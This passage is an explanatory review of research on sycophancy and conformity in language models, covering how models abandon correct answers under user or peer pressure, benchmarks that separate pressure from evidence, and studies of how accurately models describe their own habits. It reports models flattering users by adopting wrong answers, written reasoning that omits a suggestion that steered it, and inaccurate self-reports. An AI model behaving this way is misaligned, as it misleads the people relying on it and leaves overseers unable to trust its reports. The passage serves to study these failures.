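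The researchers reran the test on two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning set to maximum, and neither adopted any wrong answers on the puzzles. In conversations observed at both reasoning settings, Claude Sonnet 5's rate of adopting wrong answers on the harder puzzles fell by 7.8 percentage points. Its overall fall, from 19.2% to zero, overstates the improvement because some of its replies to the largest problems ran past the length limit and were excluded.

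The 77% for personal choices isn't clearly compliance. A user's wishes are a reason for or against a personal choice, and repeating her view shows how strong those wishes are. Still, the rates ranged from 38.6% for Grok 4.3 to 99.5% for Gemini 3 Flash, and someone who wants an independent opinion learns very little from a model that endorses almost every choice.

Models may give in more when they work as agents. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the question "Are you sure?" made models change 4% to 11% of their answers. When users asserted something false, models reversed 13% to 27.5% of their correct judgements.

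Objections can also come from other AI systems. In tests modelled on Asch's experiments with people, researchers show a model the answers of several supposed peers before it replies. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) introduced an early benchmark of this kind and found that larger models conformed less, according to the summary in *CONCAT* (2026).

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, found no such link with size among 23 open-weight models. When four peers agreed on a wrong answer, models gave up 22.8% of their correct answers on a broad multiple-choice test, 54.8% on a multiple-choice test of hard science questions and 71.0% on factual recall questions. Lucky guesses explain part of this, since the rates on the two multiple-choice tests fell to 14.7% and 34.4% among answers that a model had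 kept against one wrong peer. Peers who claimed to be certain persuaded models less than peers who only stated their answer.

### Separating pressure from good arguments

A model that never changed its answer would score perfectly on all these tests but be useless as a colleague. Researchers therefore need a control condition in which the model should change its answer.

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to pressure and to evidence. When a model had answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether it was sure. When it had answered wrongly, it received a note with relevant evidence. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, gave up 70.5% of its correct answers under pressure and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones after seeing evidence. Qwen3 8B gave up 17.1% and corrected 53.7%. Qwen3 was therefore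 much better at distinguishing pressure from evidence, although it corrected a slightly smaller share of its mistakes.

Training a model to resist pressure often made it worse at using evidence. On one set of questions, the training reduced Llama's yielding by 32.9 points but also its corrections by about 50 points. Hussain and Nielbo found a similar trade-off with peers. On the broad test, the most effective published instruction for resisting wrong peers raised the share of correct answers that models kept by 7.9 points, but it lowered the share of corrections they accepted from correct peers by 15.3 points. Asking models to reason first improved both figures, but only on subjects where they could work out the answer themselves.

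In the design used by Ma and colleagues, the evidence always supported the right answer, so a model that accepted every note would look perfectly rational. Adding notes with irrelevant or misleading evidence would show whether a model assesses the evidence or accepts anything presented as a reference.

Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, vary evidence and pressure independently around one claim. Suppose a model estimates the probability that a patient needs antibiotics. These numbers are invented:

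| | The manager is neutral | The manager pushes for antibiotics |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant detail added | 40% | 55% |
| Relevant test result added | 70% | 80% |

The test result raises the estimate by 30 points without pressure from the manager and 25 with it, an average of 27.5. The manager's pressure raises the estimate by 15 points without the test result and 10 with it, an average of 12.5. Every version of the message includes an added detail and a manager, so neither a longer message nor the manager's presence alone can explain the differences.

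Guo and Cui tested small models and found that broad differences between them could change with the choice of control or answer format. Telling a model to resist pressure sometimes pushed its answer in the direction opposite to the pressure. A model that responds this way is no more independent than one that complies, because its answer still depends on what the user wants.

Another approach is to calculate how far the model should move. *BASIL* (2025) asks a model for its initial probability and for the likelihood of the evidence, then applies Bayes' rule. If a model starts at 60% and says the evidence is twice as likely if the claim is true, it should move to 75%:

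(0.6 × 2) / (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.75

A model is inconsistent if it moves to 90% confidence when a user also endorses the claim, but its own estimates of the evidence justify only 75%. Those estimates may be wrong, so this method tests consistency rather than good judgement.

A user's opinion can also be evidence, since users are often right. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) therefore gives models the same wrong answer attributed to the user, a lookup tool, or a source with a stated accuracy rate. If a model adopted the answer as readily from the tool as from the user, a special tendency to please users would not explain its behaviour well.

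### What models report about their own behaviour

Asking a model how it usually behaves would take much less work than running all these tests. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTHABIT*, checked whether the answers would be accurate. They had 18 models carry out 86 everyday tasks three times each, and another model labelled the results on 23 aspects of behaviour, such as when an agent asks the user questions. Fourteen of the models also answered a multiple-choice question about their typical behaviour on each aspect, ten times per question.

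The models' most common answers matched their most common behaviour 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random choice. Individual models ranged from 34.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 69.6% (GPT-5.6 Terra).

A model could beat the 33.3% expected from random choice by describing how AI assistants generally behave, without any information specific to itself. Researchers could test for this by checking whether each model's answers predict its own behaviour better than they predict other models' behaviour.

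People's reports about themselves are also unreliable, but a model's mistakes needn't come from the kind of after-the-fact explanation that misled Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers. The shoppers knew which stockings they had picked but were wrong about why. Song and colleagues asked models what they typically do, which is a question about habits rather than causes. A person can often answer it by remembering past occasions, but a model answering a questionnaire may have no record of the tasks it carried out.

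Asking a model why it gave a particular answer would be a closer parallel. Hussain and Nielbo cite a 2023 study in which a suggested answer steered a model's written reasoning, but the reasoning did not mention the suggestion. The Greenfields analysts likewise repeated their agent's arguments without mentioning the agent, though some may have done so knowingly.
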